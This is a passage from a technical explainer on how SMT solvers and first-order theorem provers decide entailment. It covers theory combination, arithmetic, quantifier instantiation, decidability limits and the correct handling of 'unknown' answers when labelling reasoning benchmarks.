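Each operator comes before the things it applies to, so `(> amount 100.0)` means "the amount is over 100". The three `declare-const` lines introduce the open symbols and give each one a type, either real number or truth value. The first two `assert` lines are the premises and the third is the negated conclusion. The solver returns "unsat" for `check-sat`, so free shipping follows from the premises.

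The first line selects a logic, which in SMT-LIB means a theory plus limits on the formulas. QF_LRA stands for quantifier-free linear real arithmetic. "Quantifier-free" excludes "all" and "some", and "linear" allows sums and multiplication by fixed numbers but not the product of two unknowns. Barrett and colleagues advise naming the narrowest logic that fits, because solvers have specialized methods for many logics.

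### How the SAT part and the arithmetic part divide the work

Most SMT solvers combine clause learning (CDCL), the search method of modern SAT solvers, with a separate program for each theory. The name of this design is CDCL(T), where T stands for the theory. The solver first replaces every statement about numbers with a plain true-or-false variable, which leaves the Boolean skeleton of the problem. In the shop's case there are four variables:

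| Variable | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| e | the amount equals 120 |
| t | the amount is over 100 |
| m | the customer is a member |
| s | the order ships free |

The rule, the fact and the negated conclusion become the clauses ¬t ∨ s, ¬m ∨ s, e and ¬s. The search then runs as follows:

1. Unit propagation makes e true and s false. With s false, the two clauses from the rule make t and m false. Every variable has a value and no clause has failed, so the skeleton is satisfiable.
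2. The SAT part passes its claims about numbers to the arithmetic solver. Since e is true and t is false, they are "the amount equals 120" and "the amount is at most 100".
3. These claims clash, because 120 is not at most 100. The arithmetic solver returns the clause ¬e ∨ t, which says that an amount of 120 is over 100.
4. With this clause added, e forces t to be true, and t forces s to be true, which contradicts ¬s. The SAT part has made no decisions that it could undo, so the solver prints "unsat".

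The returned clause is the premise that the user of a SAT solver would have had to write by hand. The SMT solver produces it only when the search needs it and never has to list the corresponding facts about other amounts.

The clause is true in every case that arithmetic allows, so adding it removes no real possibility, and the final "unsat" is correct. A "sat" is correct because the arithmetic solver has found numbers that satisfy the SAT part's claims. If the order were 80 euros, "the amount equals 80" and "the amount is at most 100" would be consistent, and the solver would print "sat" with a countermodel in which a non-member pays for shipping on an 80-euro order.

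A skeleton has finitely many assignments, and each clause the arithmetic solver returns rules out at least the one the SAT part just proposed. The exchange must therefore end, provided that the arithmetic solver always reaches an answer and introduces no new statements. Short clauses make it end sooner, as they do in clause learning. For example, the clause ¬e ∨ t leaves out m because the clash doesn't depend on membership, so it rules out the clash for both members and non-members.

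Solvers usually consult the theory before the assignment is complete. *Z3 Internals*, by Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, uses the formula "x > 0 or y > 0, and x + y < 0" as an example. Suppose the SAT part decides that x > 0 is true. The arithmetic solver can then deduce from x > 0 and x + y < 0 that y > 0 is false, and the SAT part treats this like any other propagated value. Without this deduction, the SAT part could guess that y > 0 is true, and the arithmetic solver would then reject the combination.

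### Congruence closure for equality and functions

Reasoning about equality uses four rules. Everything equals itself, equality holds in both directions, and two things that equal a third equal each other. The fourth rule, congruence, is that a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs, so if a = b, then f(a) = f(b). Congruence closure is an algorithm that applies these rules to the terms in a problem until they produce no new equalities.

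Let a stand for Cicero, b for Tully and p for "was an orator". The premises are a = b and p(a), and the negated conclusion is ¬p(b). The algorithm treats p as a function that returns true or false, and sorts the terms into groups of equals. It groups p(a) with "true", p(b) with "false", and a with b. Since p(a) and p(b) apply the same function to equal inputs, the algorithm merges their groups. This puts "true" and "false" in one group, which is a contradiction. The equality solver returns the clause ¬(a = b) ∨ ¬p(a) ∨ p(b), so "Tully was an orator" follows from the premises.

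The algorithm needs no information about what a function means. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, f(x) = x follows from f³(x) = x and f⁵(x) = x, where f³(x) means f applied three times to x. Applying f twice to both sides of f³(x) = x gives f⁵(x) = f²(x), so f²(x) = x. Applying f once more gives f³(x) = f(x). Since f³(x) is also x, it follows that f(x) = x.

Only six terms matter here: x and the results of applying f to it one to five times. Each merge reduces the number of groups by one, so the process must stop. If it stops without a contradiction, treating each group as a single object gives a model. In another example, x and w each equal either y or z, and the question is whether x must equal w. The solver cvc5 returns a countermodel with two objects, where x and y are one object and w and z are the other.

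### Linear arithmetic by adding up inequalities

The clash between 120 and "at most 100" involved only one unknown. Suppose a work rota requires Maria to work at least 3 hours more than Tom, Tom to work at least 4 hours, and the two of them to work at most 10 hours in total. With x for Maria's hours and y for Tom's, the requirements are:

- x − y ≥ 3
- y ≥ 4
- x + y ≤ 10

Any two of the inequalities x + y ≤ 10, x − y ≥ 3 and y ≥ 4 can hold together, but not all three. Doubling y ≥ 4 gives 2y ≥ 8, and adding this to x − y ≥ 3 gives x + y ≥ 11, which contradicts x + y ≤ 10. Gyula Farkas proved in 1902 that whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution in the real numbers, suitable multiples of them add up to a false statement such as 11 ≤ 10. An "unsat" answer in linear real arithmetic therefore has a justification that a person can check by multiplying and adding.

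Solvers find the multiples with the simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947 to find the cheapest or most profitable plan under linear constraints. *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (Dutertre and de Moura, 2006) presents a version designed for SMT solvers. It names each sum or difference, here s = x + y and d = x − y, so that every requirement becomes a limit on a single variable: d ≥ 3, y ≥ 4 and s ≤ 10. It then fixes one violated limit at a time.

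1. The solver starts with x = 0 and y = 4. This makes s = 4 and d = −4, so d is below its limit of 3.
2. Since d = x − y, raising x raises d. Nothing limits x, so the solver sets it to 7, which brings d up to 3. But now s is 11, above its limit of 10.
3. To see how to lower s, the solver rewrites it in terms of d and y. Since x = d + y, s = d + 2y. Lowering s would mean lowering d or y, and both are already at their lowest permitted values. No solution exists.

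The coefficients in s = d + 2y are the multipliers from the hand calculation, 1 for d ≥ 3 and 2 for y ≥ 4. The solver can take its explanation directly from this equation. It returns a clause that is true only if at least one of the three requirements is false.

This version suits CDCL(T) because the equations for s and d hold throughout the run. The SAT part's decisions only tighten some limits, and backtracking only loosens them. *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* reports that Dutertre and de Moura's algorithm is the core of linear arithmetic in nearly every leading SMT solver, including Z3. The solvers compute with exact fractions, so rounding can't produce a wrong answer. But on problems where most of the difficulty is in the arithmetic, Barrett and colleagues note that SMT solvers are usually slower than tools that round.

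SMT solvers do better when a problem mixes inequalities with many either-or conditions. Barrett and colleagues ask whether two machines can finish three jobs within 30 minutes. Job 1 needs 10 minutes on machine 1 and then 5 on machine 2. Job 2 needs 20 minutes on machine 2 and then 5 on machine 1. Job 3 needs 5 minutes on machine 1 and then 5 on machine 2. On each machine, one job in each pair must finish before the other starts. That makes six either-or conditions and 64 ways to settle them. The SAT part proposes an order, and the arithmetic solver tests whether start times exist for it. Such times exist if job 2 goes first on machine 2, which is then busy for exactly 30 minutes.

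### Why whole numbers can change the verdict

The formula "x is above 5 and below 6" is satisfiable if x is a real number, because x can be 5.5, but unsatisfiable if x is an integer. In SMT-LIB the user declares x as `Real` or `Int`, and the rest of the formula can stay the same.

The choice between integers and real numbers also affects which conclusions follow. If the shop's order amount is an integer number of euros, "the order is over 100 euros" entails "the order is at least 101 euros". If it is a real number, an order of 100.50 euros is a countermodel. Because prices include cents, declaring the amount as an integer number of euros would give the shop a wrong verdict, but declaring it as an integer number of cents would not.

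It isn't always obvious which type is right. In the puzzle about Alice and Bob, the second condition refers to 22 years from now, and the solution is 18 and 14. Barrett and colleagues set an exercise that changes the 22 years to 20. The equations then give Alice 16⅔ years and Bob 13⅓, so the solver prints "unsat" with integer ages and "sat" with real ages. Someone can be 16⅔ years old, but ages in puzzles are usually whole numbers, so the right verdict depends on how the reader interprets the question.

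Every integer solution of a linear formula without "all" or "some" is also a real solution. So if the formula has no real solution, it has no integer solution, and an entailment that holds over the reals also holds over the integers. The reverse is not always true, and Nelson and Oppen (1979), in *Simplification by Cooperating Decision Procedures*, give the example x + x ≠ 5, which is true for every integer but false for the real number 2.5. Their program, which simplified formulas for checking software, used a procedure for real numbers and so could not prove such formulas. They accepted this because such formulas were fairly rare in their work, and they added shortcuts such as replacing x < y with x ≤ y − 1 for integers.

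Today's solvers handle integer variables by first solving the constraints over the real numbers. If simplex gives an integer variable a fractional value, the solver branches. For example, given x > 5 and x < 6, simplex might return x = 5.5, and the SAT part then has to choose between x ≤ 5 and x ≥ 6. The first contradicts x > 5 and the second contradicts x < 6, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

Branching alone can run forever. The equation 2x − 2y = 1 has real solutions of any size, so each time the solver rules out one fractional solution, it can find another. A divisibility test shows that the equation has no integer solutions, because the left side is even for all integers x and y, while the right side is odd. Bjørner and colleagues describe a general form of this test, which Z3 applies to the simplex equations before it branches.

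Another way to remove fractions is to add a cut, an inequality that every integer solution satisfies but the current fractional solution does not. For example, 2x + 2y ≤ 5 permits x = 2.5 and y = 0. Dividing by 2 gives x + y ≤ 2.5, and because x + y is an integer, it can be at most 2. The cut x + y ≤ 2 excludes the fractional solution without excluding any integer solution. Ralph Gomory showed in 1958 how to derive cuts from the simplex equations, and Z3 uses his method alongside others.

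Sometimes the solver doesn't need to branch or cut because an integer solution is close by. Bjørner and colleagues give an example where y is half of x, z is a third of x, and x is between 3 and 10. Simplex starts with x = 3, which makes y a fraction. Moving x to 6 gives the integers y = 3 and z = 2.

### How separate solvers share equalities

Many problems need several theories at once. For example, x ≤ y and y ≤ x entail f(x) = f(y), because two numbers that are each at most the other must be equal. The arithmetic solver uses the simplex method, which has no rules for f, so it checks only x ≤ y and y ≤ x and finds them satisfiable. The equality solver uses congruence closure, which has no rules for ≤, so it checks only the negated conclusion f(x) ≠ f(y) and finds that satisfiable too. If the two worked alone, the SMT solver would wrongly report a countermodel.

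The method in Nelson and Oppen's 1979 paper combines the solvers by having them exchange equalities between variables. For example, the arithmetic solver might deduce x = y and pass it to the equality solver, which uses congruence closure to derive f(x) = f(y). If the input also requires f(x) ≠ f(y), that is a contradiction.

Some formulas mix theories inside a single term. In lecture slides for a Stanford course, Manna (2008), in *Combining Decision Procedures*, gives this example:

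f(f(x) − f(y)) ≠ f(z), x ≤ y, y + z ≤ x, 0 ≤ z

The minus sign belongs to arithmetic but sits between two uses of f. The solver first separates the theories by naming the mixed parts, a step that the textbook chapter *Deciding a Combination of Theories* calls purification. Let u = f(x), v = f(y) and w = u − v. The equality solver receives u = f(x), v = f(y) and f(w) ≠ f(z). The arithmetic solver receives w = u − v and the three inequalities. The solvers then take turns:

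| Solver | Derives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | x = y | z is not negative, so y + z ≤ x gives y ≤ x, and x ≤ y is a premise |
| Equality | u = v | f gives equal results for equal inputs |
| Arithmetic | w = z | w = u − v = 0, and x = y leaves only 0 for z |
| Equality | contradiction | w = z gives f(w) = f(z), but f(w) ≠ f(z) |

Each turn adds an equality that one solver lacked. Among n variables, at most n − 1 equalities can add anything new, so the exchange always ends.

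When the exchange ends without a contradiction, the argument that passing equalities is enough depends on a property called convexity. A theory is convex if, whenever a set of its formulas implies that at least one of several equalities holds, it also implies a particular one of them. Linear arithmetic over the reals is convex, and so is the theory of equality and functions. Once both solvers have shared every equality they can derive, convexity means that the remaining equalities can all be false at once. Each solver therefore has a model in which shared variables are equal only where the solvers have derived an equality. Because the two models agree about which shared variables are equal, they can be combined into one. According to de Moura and Bjørner (2008), a solver can safely treat two variables as different if the other side does not imply that they are equal.

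The method works under three conditions:

- The formula contains no "all" or "some".
- The theories have no symbol in common except equality.
- Each theory is stably infinite, which means that any satisfiable formula without "all" or "some" also has a model with infinitely many objects.

The last condition guarantees that the two models can have the same number of objects, which is necessary for combining them. Without it, the solvers can miss a contradiction. For example, three one-bit numbers x, y and z cannot all differ from each other, because the only values are 0 and 1. But the statements x ≠ y, y ≠ z and x ≠ z use only equality, so they go to the equality solver, which finds a model with three objects. The solver for one-bit numbers receives no statements that it could find contradictory. Later combination methods relax this condition.

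### Why integers need case splits

Linear integer arithmetic is not convex. In Manna's example, x is an integer from 1 to 2, and f(x) differs from both f(1) and f(2). No such x exists, because x must be 1 or 2, so f(x) must equal f(1) or f(2).

After purification, the arithmetic solver has a = 1, b = 2 and 1 ≤ x ≤ 2, and the equality solver has f(x) ≠ f(a) and f(x) ≠ f(b). Since x is an integer, the arithmetic solver can derive "x = a or x = b", but it can't derive either equality on its own, so it has no equality to pass to the equality solver. The SMT solver therefore has to split the problem into cases. If x = a, congruence closure derives f(x) = f(a), and if x = b, it derives f(x) = f(b). Both contradict the constraints, so the formula is unsatisfiable. If x is a real number, the same formula is satisfiable, because x can be 1.5 and f(1.5) can differ from f(1) and f(2).

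A split can also lead to a model. Manna extends the range of x to the integers from 1 to 3, and requires f(x) to differ from f(1) and f(3), and f(1) to differ from f(2). The cases x = 1 and x = 3 lead to contradictions, but x = 2 is consistent with all the constraints, so the formula is satisfiable.

The simplest way to organise the splits is to guess which shared variables are equal and have each solver check the guess. Manna points out that twelve shared variables allow more than four million such guesses. The solvers can avoid most of them by passing on the equalities they derive and splitting only where they derive an "or".

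### Bit-vectors, arrays and strings

Bit-vectors are values with a fixed number of binary digits, like those in a computer's memory, and they wrap around when they grow too large. The formula x + 1 > x is valid for integers but not for eight-bit numbers from 0 to 255, where 255 + 1 gives 0. Z3 gives each bit a true-or-false variable and translates the arithmetic into clauses, a technique called bit-blasting. Bjørner and colleagues report that this has worked well for 32-bit programs but struggles with the 256-bit numbers of blockchain contracts.

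An array stores a value at each index, and the theory of arrays has one operation for reading and one for writing. After a program writes v at index i, reading index j gives v if i = j and the old value at j otherwise, so the solver may have to consider both cases. Barrett and colleagues use this theory to prove that swapping two equal entries leaves an array unchanged.

The theory of strings covers text of any length, with operations such as joining, measuring and searching. Barrett and colleagues ask whether two strings of at most two characters can produce "abbaabb" with three joins. The strings "a" and "bb" can. Joining them gives "abb", adding "a" to the end gives "abba", and adding "abb" gives "abbaabb".

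### Which theories a solver can always decide

A theory is decidable for a given class of formulas if some procedure always stops with the right answer. The table below covers formulas without "all" and "some".

| Theory | Decidable? | Why, or at what cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and uninterpreted functions | yes | congruence closure is fast on lists of literals |
| Linear real arithmetic | yes | simplex is fast in practice |
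| Linear integer arithmetic | yes | branching and cuts can make it much slower |
| Bit-vectors and floating-point numbers | yes | each variable has finitely many values |
| Arrays | yes | case splits on equal indices can multiply |
| Nonlinear real arithmetic | yes | the cost can grow as a double exponential |
| Strings | only in part | equations between joined strings are decidable, the full set of operations is not |
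| Nonlinear integer arithmetic | no | no procedure can exist |

A combination of decidable theories is also decidable if it meets Nelson and Oppen's conditions.

Nonlinear arithmetic allows products of unknowns, such as x·y or x². Alfred Tarski showed that it is decidable over the reals, and Z3 has a complete procedure for that case. Because that procedure is slow, Z3 first tries faster steps. It treats each product as a new variable and derives bounds on it. For example, Bjørner and colleagues show that x ≤ −2 and y ≥ 3 imply x·x·y ≥ 12.

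In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has an integer solution. Trying one combination of integers after another will eventually find a solution if there is one, but if there is none, the search never ends. Even when a solution exists, finding it can take impractically long. The solution to x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 that Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found in 2019 uses 17-digit numbers.

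Solvers still accept such formulas and use methods that often work, but may run until the time limit or print "unknown". A user can avoid this by giving every variable a lower and an upper limit, which leaves the solver finitely many cases to check. An "unsat" then shows only that no countermodel exists within those limits, so it proves the conclusion in general only if the premises already imply the limits.

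## What happens when the premises say "all" or "some"?

The arguments about Cicero, the shop's order and the work rota concern particular named things. "All cats are animals" concerns every cat, named or not. A solver can't go through them one by one, so it has to choose which individuals to apply the premise to. If it finds no contradiction among those, further reasoning is needed to show that there is none.

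### Predicates, "all" and "some"

First-order logic adds predicates and quantifiers to propositional logic. A predicate stands for a property or relation, as in cat(x) or taller(x, y). The quantifier ∀x means "for every x" and ∃x means "for at least one x". The objects in a case make up its domain, and x can be any of them.

"All cats are animals" becomes ∀x (cat(x) → animal(x)). This formula is true even when there are no cats, so on its own it doesn't entail that an animal exists. "Everything is an animal" does entail that, because the domain always has at least one object, as Barrett and colleagues specify.

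The order of quantifiers matters. "Everyone has someone taller" is ∀x ∃y taller(y, x), where the taller person can be different for each x. "Someone is taller than everyone" is ∃y ∀x taller(y, x), a much stronger claim because the same person must be taller than everyone. Negation swaps the quantifiers, so "no animal exists" is the same as "everything is a non-animal", ∀x ¬animal(x).

### Skolemisation: a name for "some"

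Solvers remove "some" by introducing new names, a step called Skolemisation. For example, "some cat is asleep" becomes cat(k) ∧ asleep(k), where k is a new name for that cat. If "some" comes after "all", the object may differ for each x that "all" covers, so the solver uses a new function instead of a single name. "Everyone has someone taller" becomes ∀x taller(s(x), x), where s(x) stands for someone taller than x.

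The new formula is satisfiable exactly when the old one is. If everyone has someone taller, s can be defined to map each person to someone taller, and if such an s exists, everyone has someone taller. As with Tseitin's translation, the step preserves satisfiability but not equivalence, because the new formula is false when s maps anyone to a person who isn't taller, even if the old one is true.

### Instantiation: particular cases of "all"

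To test whether "all cats are animals" and "Tom is a cat" entail "some animal exists", the solver receives the premises and the negated conclusion:

1. ∀x (cat(x) → animal(x))
2. cat(tom)
3. ∀x ¬animal(x)

A formula that holds for every x also holds for Tom, so the solver can put Tom in place of x, a step called instantiation. This turns the first formula into cat(tom) → animal(tom) and the third into ¬animal(tom). Since Tom is a cat, the first instance implies that he is an animal, which contradicts ¬animal(tom). The solver prints "unsat", so the conclusion follows.

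The SAT part of an SMT solver treats each "all" formula as a single true-or-false variable. When the SAT part makes that variable true, an instantiation module adds clauses of the form "if this holds for everything, it holds for Tom". Like the clauses that an arithmetic solver returns, these are true in every case, so an "unsat" from a few instances is correct even if the solver never tried the others.

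In 1930 Jacques Herbrand proved that when formulas are unsatisfiable and involve no theory such as arithmetic, a finite number of instances is always enough to show this, but finding those instances is difficult.

### Choosing instances by matching patterns

The most common method is E-matching. For each "all" formula, the solver or the user selects a pattern, a piece of the formula that contains its variables. When a term matching the pattern appears during the search, the solver creates the corresponding instance. In the cat example, the pattern cat(x) matches cat(tom), and the resulting instance contains animal(tom), which matches the pattern animal(x) in the third formula.

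The solver uses known equalities when it matches patterns. Bjørner and colleagues give the formulas ∀x f(g(x, c)) = a, b = c, g(c, b) = c and f(b) ≠ a. No term has exactly the form of the pattern g(x, c), but g(c, b) equals g(c, c) because b = c, so the solver sets x to c. This gives the instance f(g(c, c)) = a. Since g(c, c) equals c and c equals b, it follows that f(b) = a, which contradicts f(b) ≠ a.

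If a pattern is too narrow, the solver can miss an instance it needs. Suppose that f(g(x)) = x for every x, that g(a) = g(b), and that a ≠ b. Setting x to a and to b gives a = f(g(a)) = f(g(b)) = b, which contradicts a ≠ b. But the formulas about a and b don't contain f, so the pattern f(g(x)) matches nothing. In a similar example in Microsoft's guide to Z3, the solver fails with the pattern f(g(x)) and succeeds with g(x).

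A broad pattern can produce instances without end. In *Conflicts, Models and Heuristics for Quantifier Instantiation in SMT*, Reynolds (2017) gives the example of ∀x f(f(x)) = f(x) and f(a) = a, with the pattern f(x). The term f(a) produces an instance containing f(f(a)), which produces one containing f(f(f(a))), and so on. Solvers have heuristics to break these matching loops, but even successful runs can be wasteful. Reynolds reports that the typical solved problem took between 100 and 1,000 instances, and that Z3 used more than 19.5 million to solve one.

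A solver can reduce this waste by first looking for an instance that by itself contradicts the known facts. If every guest eats meat or fish, and Dan is a guest who eats neither, the instance about Dan is enough, and the solver doesn't need the instances about other guests. Adding this step to CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, let it solve 807 more problems from three libraries, with about 847 million fewer instances.

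E-matching can lead to "unsat" but can't justify "sat". In Reynolds's example, the premises "everything is P" and "nothing is P" contradict each other, but they contain no name or other term for a pattern to match, so E-matching creates no instances. A solver that runs out of matches therefore has to print "unknown" or try something else.

### Building a candidate model and checking it

In model-based instantiation, the solver first builds a candidate model of the formulas that have no "all". It then uses another satisfiability query to check whether any object in the model violates an "all" formula. If none does, the candidate satisfies every formula and the solver returns "sat". Otherwise, the solver adds the violated formula's instance for that object and builds a new candidate.

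Suppose the premises are "all cats are animals" and "Tom is a cat", and the conclusion is "Rex is an animal". The negated conclusion is ¬animal(rex). The solver's first candidate model might make Tom a cat but not an animal. This violates the first premise, so the solver adds cat(tom) → animal(tom). In the next candidate, Tom is both, Rex is neither, and nothing else is a cat. No object violates the premise, so the solver prints "sat" and gives this candidate as a countermodel. E-matching alone would create the instance about Tom and then run out of matches without settling whether the conclusion follows.

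*A Formal Model to Prove Instantiation Termination for E-matching-Based Axiomatisations (2024)* explains that program verifiers usually aim for "unsat" and rely on E-matching, while users who want models can turn to model-based instantiation. According to Barrett and colleagues, cvc5 by default normally answers only "unsat" or "unknown" on formulas with quantifiers, and users must switch on model-based instantiation or another model-finding option to get "sat". Someone who labels reasoning problems with the default settings could therefore fail to label many of the undetermined ones.

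### Expanding over a finite domain

If the domain is a known finite list, a quantifier is shorthand for a statement that names each item. If the people in a room are Ann, Bob and Cleo, "everyone is funny" means "Ann is funny and Bob is funny and Cleo is funny", and "someone is funny" means "Ann is funny or Bob is funny or Cleo is funny". A SAT solver can handle these expanded statements.

When the premises don't fix the domain, a solver can look for a countermodel with one object, then two, and so on. If it finds a countermodel of any size, it answers "sat" and the conclusion doesn't follow. Finding none with up to five objects shows only that any countermodel needs at least six. Reynolds, Tinelli and Barrett (2017), in *Constraint Solving for Finite Model Finding in SMT Solvers*, built this search into CVC4. It works when the quantifiers range over user-declared types, such as "person",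 or over built-in finite types, such as bit-vectors, but not when they range over all integers. The search also skips groups of instances that the current candidate model already satisfies.

In the Bernays–Schönfinkel class, the number of names limits how large a model needs to be. The class contains the formulas that have no function symbols and can be written with every "some" before every "all", so Skolemisation introduces only names and no functions. Removing the unnamed objects from a model keeps each "all" formula true, because the formula then covers fewer objects and no function can point to a removed one. A satisfiable formula with n names after Skolemisation therefore has a model with at most n objects, or with one object if there are no names. Expanding over the names decides whether the formula is satisfiable, although ten names and three variables already give 1,000 instances.

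Many textbook syllogisms belong to this class, including both arguments about Tom. The premise "everyone has someone taller" does not, because its "some" comes after its "all". The same sentence can be used as a conclusion, because its negation, "there is someone whom nobody is taller than", has the quantifiers in the permitted order.

| Method | When it can print "unsat" | When it can print "sat" | When it gives no answer |
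|---|---|---|---|
| E-matching | the instances it has added are contradictory | never on its own | no pattern matches, or the matches never end |
| Model-based instantiation | the instances it has added are contradictory | a candidate satisfies every "all" formula | every candidate fails and the search goes on |
| Finite expansion | a proven limit on the domain's size covers every case | it finds a model of some finite size | every model is infinite or too large to find |

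### What no procedure can do

In 1929 Kurt Gödel proved that every valid formula of first-order logic has a proof. A program can list all possible proofs one by one, so if a conclusion follows from the premises, the program will eventually reach a proof. But Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this and also stop with the right answer whenever the conclusion does not follow. Logicians call such a problem semi-decidable.

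A user also can't calculate how long to wait. If a program could calculate from the size of a problem the longest time a search might need to find a proof, the user could wait that long and, if the search had found none, conclude that no proof exists. This would decide every problem, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

This means that a complete search on the two queries of an entailment test will eventually confirm that C follows or that C is contradicted, if either is true. If C is undetermined, both searches may run forever, so "undetermined" is in general the hardest label for a solver to establish.

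Arithmetic makes the position worse. Linear integer arithmetic with quantifiers is still decidable by itself, but adding uninterpreted functions destroys even semi-decidability. To see why, take two premises about a function m on the integers:

- ∀x m(x, 0) = 0
- ∀x ∀y m(x, y + 1) = m(x, y) + x

Together, these premises force the function m to be multiplication. For every polynomial equation, they therefore entail either "this equation has an integer solution" or "it has none", whichever is true. If a program could eventually confirm every entailment, running it on both statements until one succeeded would show whether the equation has a solution. By Matiyasevich's theorem, no procedure can do this for every polynomial equation. So when premises mix quantifiers, functions and integers, any given solver will fail to confirm some conclusions that follow, however long it runs.

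### A countermodel that has to be infinite

Suppose the premises are that for every person there is someone taller, that "taller" is transitive (if x is taller than y and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z), and that nobody is taller than themselves. It does not follow that Ann is taller than Bob. In one countermodel, the people are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, "taller" means "greater", Ann is 0 and Bob is 1. Every number has a greater one, and the other two premises also hold, but 0 is not greater than 1. If Ann is 1 and Bob is 0 instead, the premises still hold and Ann is taller, so the conclusion is undetermined.

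No finite group can satisfy these premises. If we start with Ann and keep choosing someone taller, a finite group eventually forces us to choose someone already in the chain. By transitivity, that person would be taller than themselves, which is impossible. A solver that tries domains of one, two, three people and so on therefore never finds a model. Model-based instantiation also fails, because it builds finite candidates for a type such as "person", and in each candidate somebody has no one taller than them. According to Microsoft's guide, Z3 will probably keep running without returning an answer when a formula has only infinite models.

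A checker that expanded the premises over a fixed list of people would find both queries unsatisfiable and report that the premises contradict one another. This would be worse than giving no answer, because the contradiction arises only in finite groups, and the premises don't require the group to be finite.

Such cases also arise in practice. *An Infinite Needle in a Finite Haystack* (Elad, Padon and Shoham, 2023) describes a machine that outputs a value in its first round and may repeat earlier values in later rounds. The task is to prove that it never outputs two different values. One premise says that any value from a later round also appeared in some earlier round. Tracing a value back this way need not lead to the first round, because first-order logic permits an infinite descending sequence of rounds that never reaches it. One value can fill that whole sequence while the first round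 outputs another. Once the user adds the premise that each value has an earliest round, existing solvers find the proof.

Elad and colleagues wrote a program that searches for infinite models with a repeating pattern. It describes the objects by integers and the relations by simple formulas about those integers. The height example fits this form, with x + 1 as the person taller than x. Checking a description then requires only linear integer arithmetic with quantifiers, which is decidable. The program found countermodels for all 21 of their test problems, while Z3, cvc5 and the theorem prover Vampire solved none. They chose problems with infinite countermodels, so the result shows a weakness in the other tools but not how often users encounter it. Parsert, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Experiments on Infinite Model Finding in SMT Solving*, found that leading SMT solvers fail even on very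 small problems of this kind.

### Theorem provers that derive consequences

First-order theorem provers such as Vampire and Prover9 also negate the conclusion and look for a contradiction, but they work mainly by deriving new clauses. In the cat example, the clauses are ¬cat(x) ∨ animal(x), cat(tom) and ¬animal(x), where x stands for any individual. Resolving the first with the third gives ¬cat(x), "nothing is a cat", and resolving that with cat(tom) gives the empty clause, which is a contradiction. The prover derives the general statement ¬cat(x) without first choosing an individual. Vampire uses superposition, an extension of resolution that also replaces terms with equal terms.

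A prover can sometimes show that a conclusion does not follow. Without the premise "Tom is a cat", the prover derives "nothing is a cat" and then has nothing new to derive, so the set of clauses is saturated. If the prover's rules are complete, meaning they always derive a contradiction when one exists, a saturated set without a contradiction is satisfiable. The countermodel here has no cats and no animals. According to Bjørner and colleagues, Z3 lacks this saturation test.

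Saturation can show that an infinite countermodel exists without building it. Janota, Rawson and Schulz (2026), in *Case Study*, examined the Equational Theories Project, in which mathematicians settled 22,028,942 questions of whether one algebraic law implies another. For example, x * y = y * x does not imply (x * y) * z = x * (y * z), because taking the average of two numbers obeys the first law but not the second. Vampire refuted 13,854,015 of the implications with finite countermodels and another 817 by saturation. After a longer search for finite models, 304 remained that only saturation had refuted, and 196 of these have no finite countermodel.

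Finite countermodels thus refuted all but a tiny fraction of the false implications, although these laws are short and use a single operation. For the hard cases, Janota and colleagues turned the saturated equations into simplification rules. The objects of the countermodel are expressions, and two expressions count as the same object if the rules reduce them to the same form.

The theorem prover Vampire reports "Theorem" when the conclusion follows from the premises, "CounterSatisfiable" when it does not, and "ContradictoryAxioms" when it finds that the premises alone are unsatisfiable (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025, *The Vampire Diary*). "CounterSatisfiable" covers both contradicted and undetermined conclusions, so telling them apart takes a second query with the opposite conclusion. A "Theorem" result does not guarantee that the premises are consistent, because Vampire stops at the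 first contradiction it finds.

An SMT solver suits arguments about amounts, dates and schedules, where a few general rules apply to named things. A first-order prover suits chains of "all" and "some" statements about relations, particularly when the proof needs general intermediate steps. Prover9, a first-order prover, has no built-in arithmetic for its proofs, so users must state the necessary facts about numbers as premises. Its companion program Mace4 searches for finite countermodels, and the two can handle many small problems with three possible labels. For a puzzle about a fixed list of people, expanding the quantifiers and running a SAT solver is usually simplest.

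The division has become less sharp. Vampire now reasons about arithmetic and passes some arithmetic questions to Z3. In one example from Bártek and colleagues, the premise is that, for every integer x, either x has property P, 3x is below 0, or x is at least 1. Z3 finds that only x = 0 makes the last two conditions false, so Vampire derives P(0). Vampire can also prove by induction that summing two lists separately and adding the results gives the same total as summing the joined list, which Bártek and colleagues believe Z3 and cvc5 cannot yet prove.

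### "Unknown" is not a verdict about the argument

cvc5's *UnknownExplanation*, a page of the solver's documentation, lists reasons for the answer "unknown", such as reaching a limit on time or memory, an incomplete method and an unsupported feature. None of them makes the conclusion undetermined. If a script maps every "unknown" to undetermined, some conclusions that do follow will get the wrong label. A language model that finds the proof the solver missed would then lose a point for a correct answer.

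One of the two queries can still give partial information when the other returns "unknown":

| P with C | P with ¬C | What the answers establish |
|---|---|---|
| unknown | unsat | C follows, though the premises may be inconsistent |
| unsat | unknown | ¬C follows, though the premises may be inconsistent |
| sat | unknown | C is not contradicted, but it may follow or be undetermined |
| unknown | sat | C does not follow, but it may be contradicted or undetermined |
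| unknown | unknown | nothing |

A careful evaluator records the reason for each "unknown" and retries the problem with a longer time limit and a different kind of tool. A model finder may succeed where a proof search ran out of time, or vice versa. Checking the premises alone can settle the first two rows. Problems that stay open should not be marked undetermined in the answer key.

Leaving out problems that a solver can't solve may make a test easier than its description suggests, because these problems tend to involve nested quantifiers, functions or long proofs. The evaluator should therefore publish how many problems each tool left unsolved and under which limits. Time limits also make labels depend on the computer, because a faster machine may finish a proof that a slower one abandons. Vampire can instead limit the number of processor instructions, which Bártek and colleagues report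 gives more stable results across machines.

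## How do we know that the solver's own answer is right?

A wrong "sat" or "unsat" is worse than "unknown" because it looks just like a right answer. Solvers such as Z3 and cvc5 have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, which their developers keep changing to make the solvers faster, and some of those lines contain mistakes. Users don't have to trust all that code, because they can ask the solver for evidence and check it with a much simpler program.

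### Checking a "sat" answer

A "sat" answer comes with a model, which anyone can check by putting its values into the formulas. In the puzzle about Alice and Bob, the solver gave ages of 18 and 14. In 10 years Alice will be 28, which is twice Bob's current age, and in 22 years Bob will be 36, which is twice Alice's current age. This check is valid however the solver found the numbers, even if its search had a bug.

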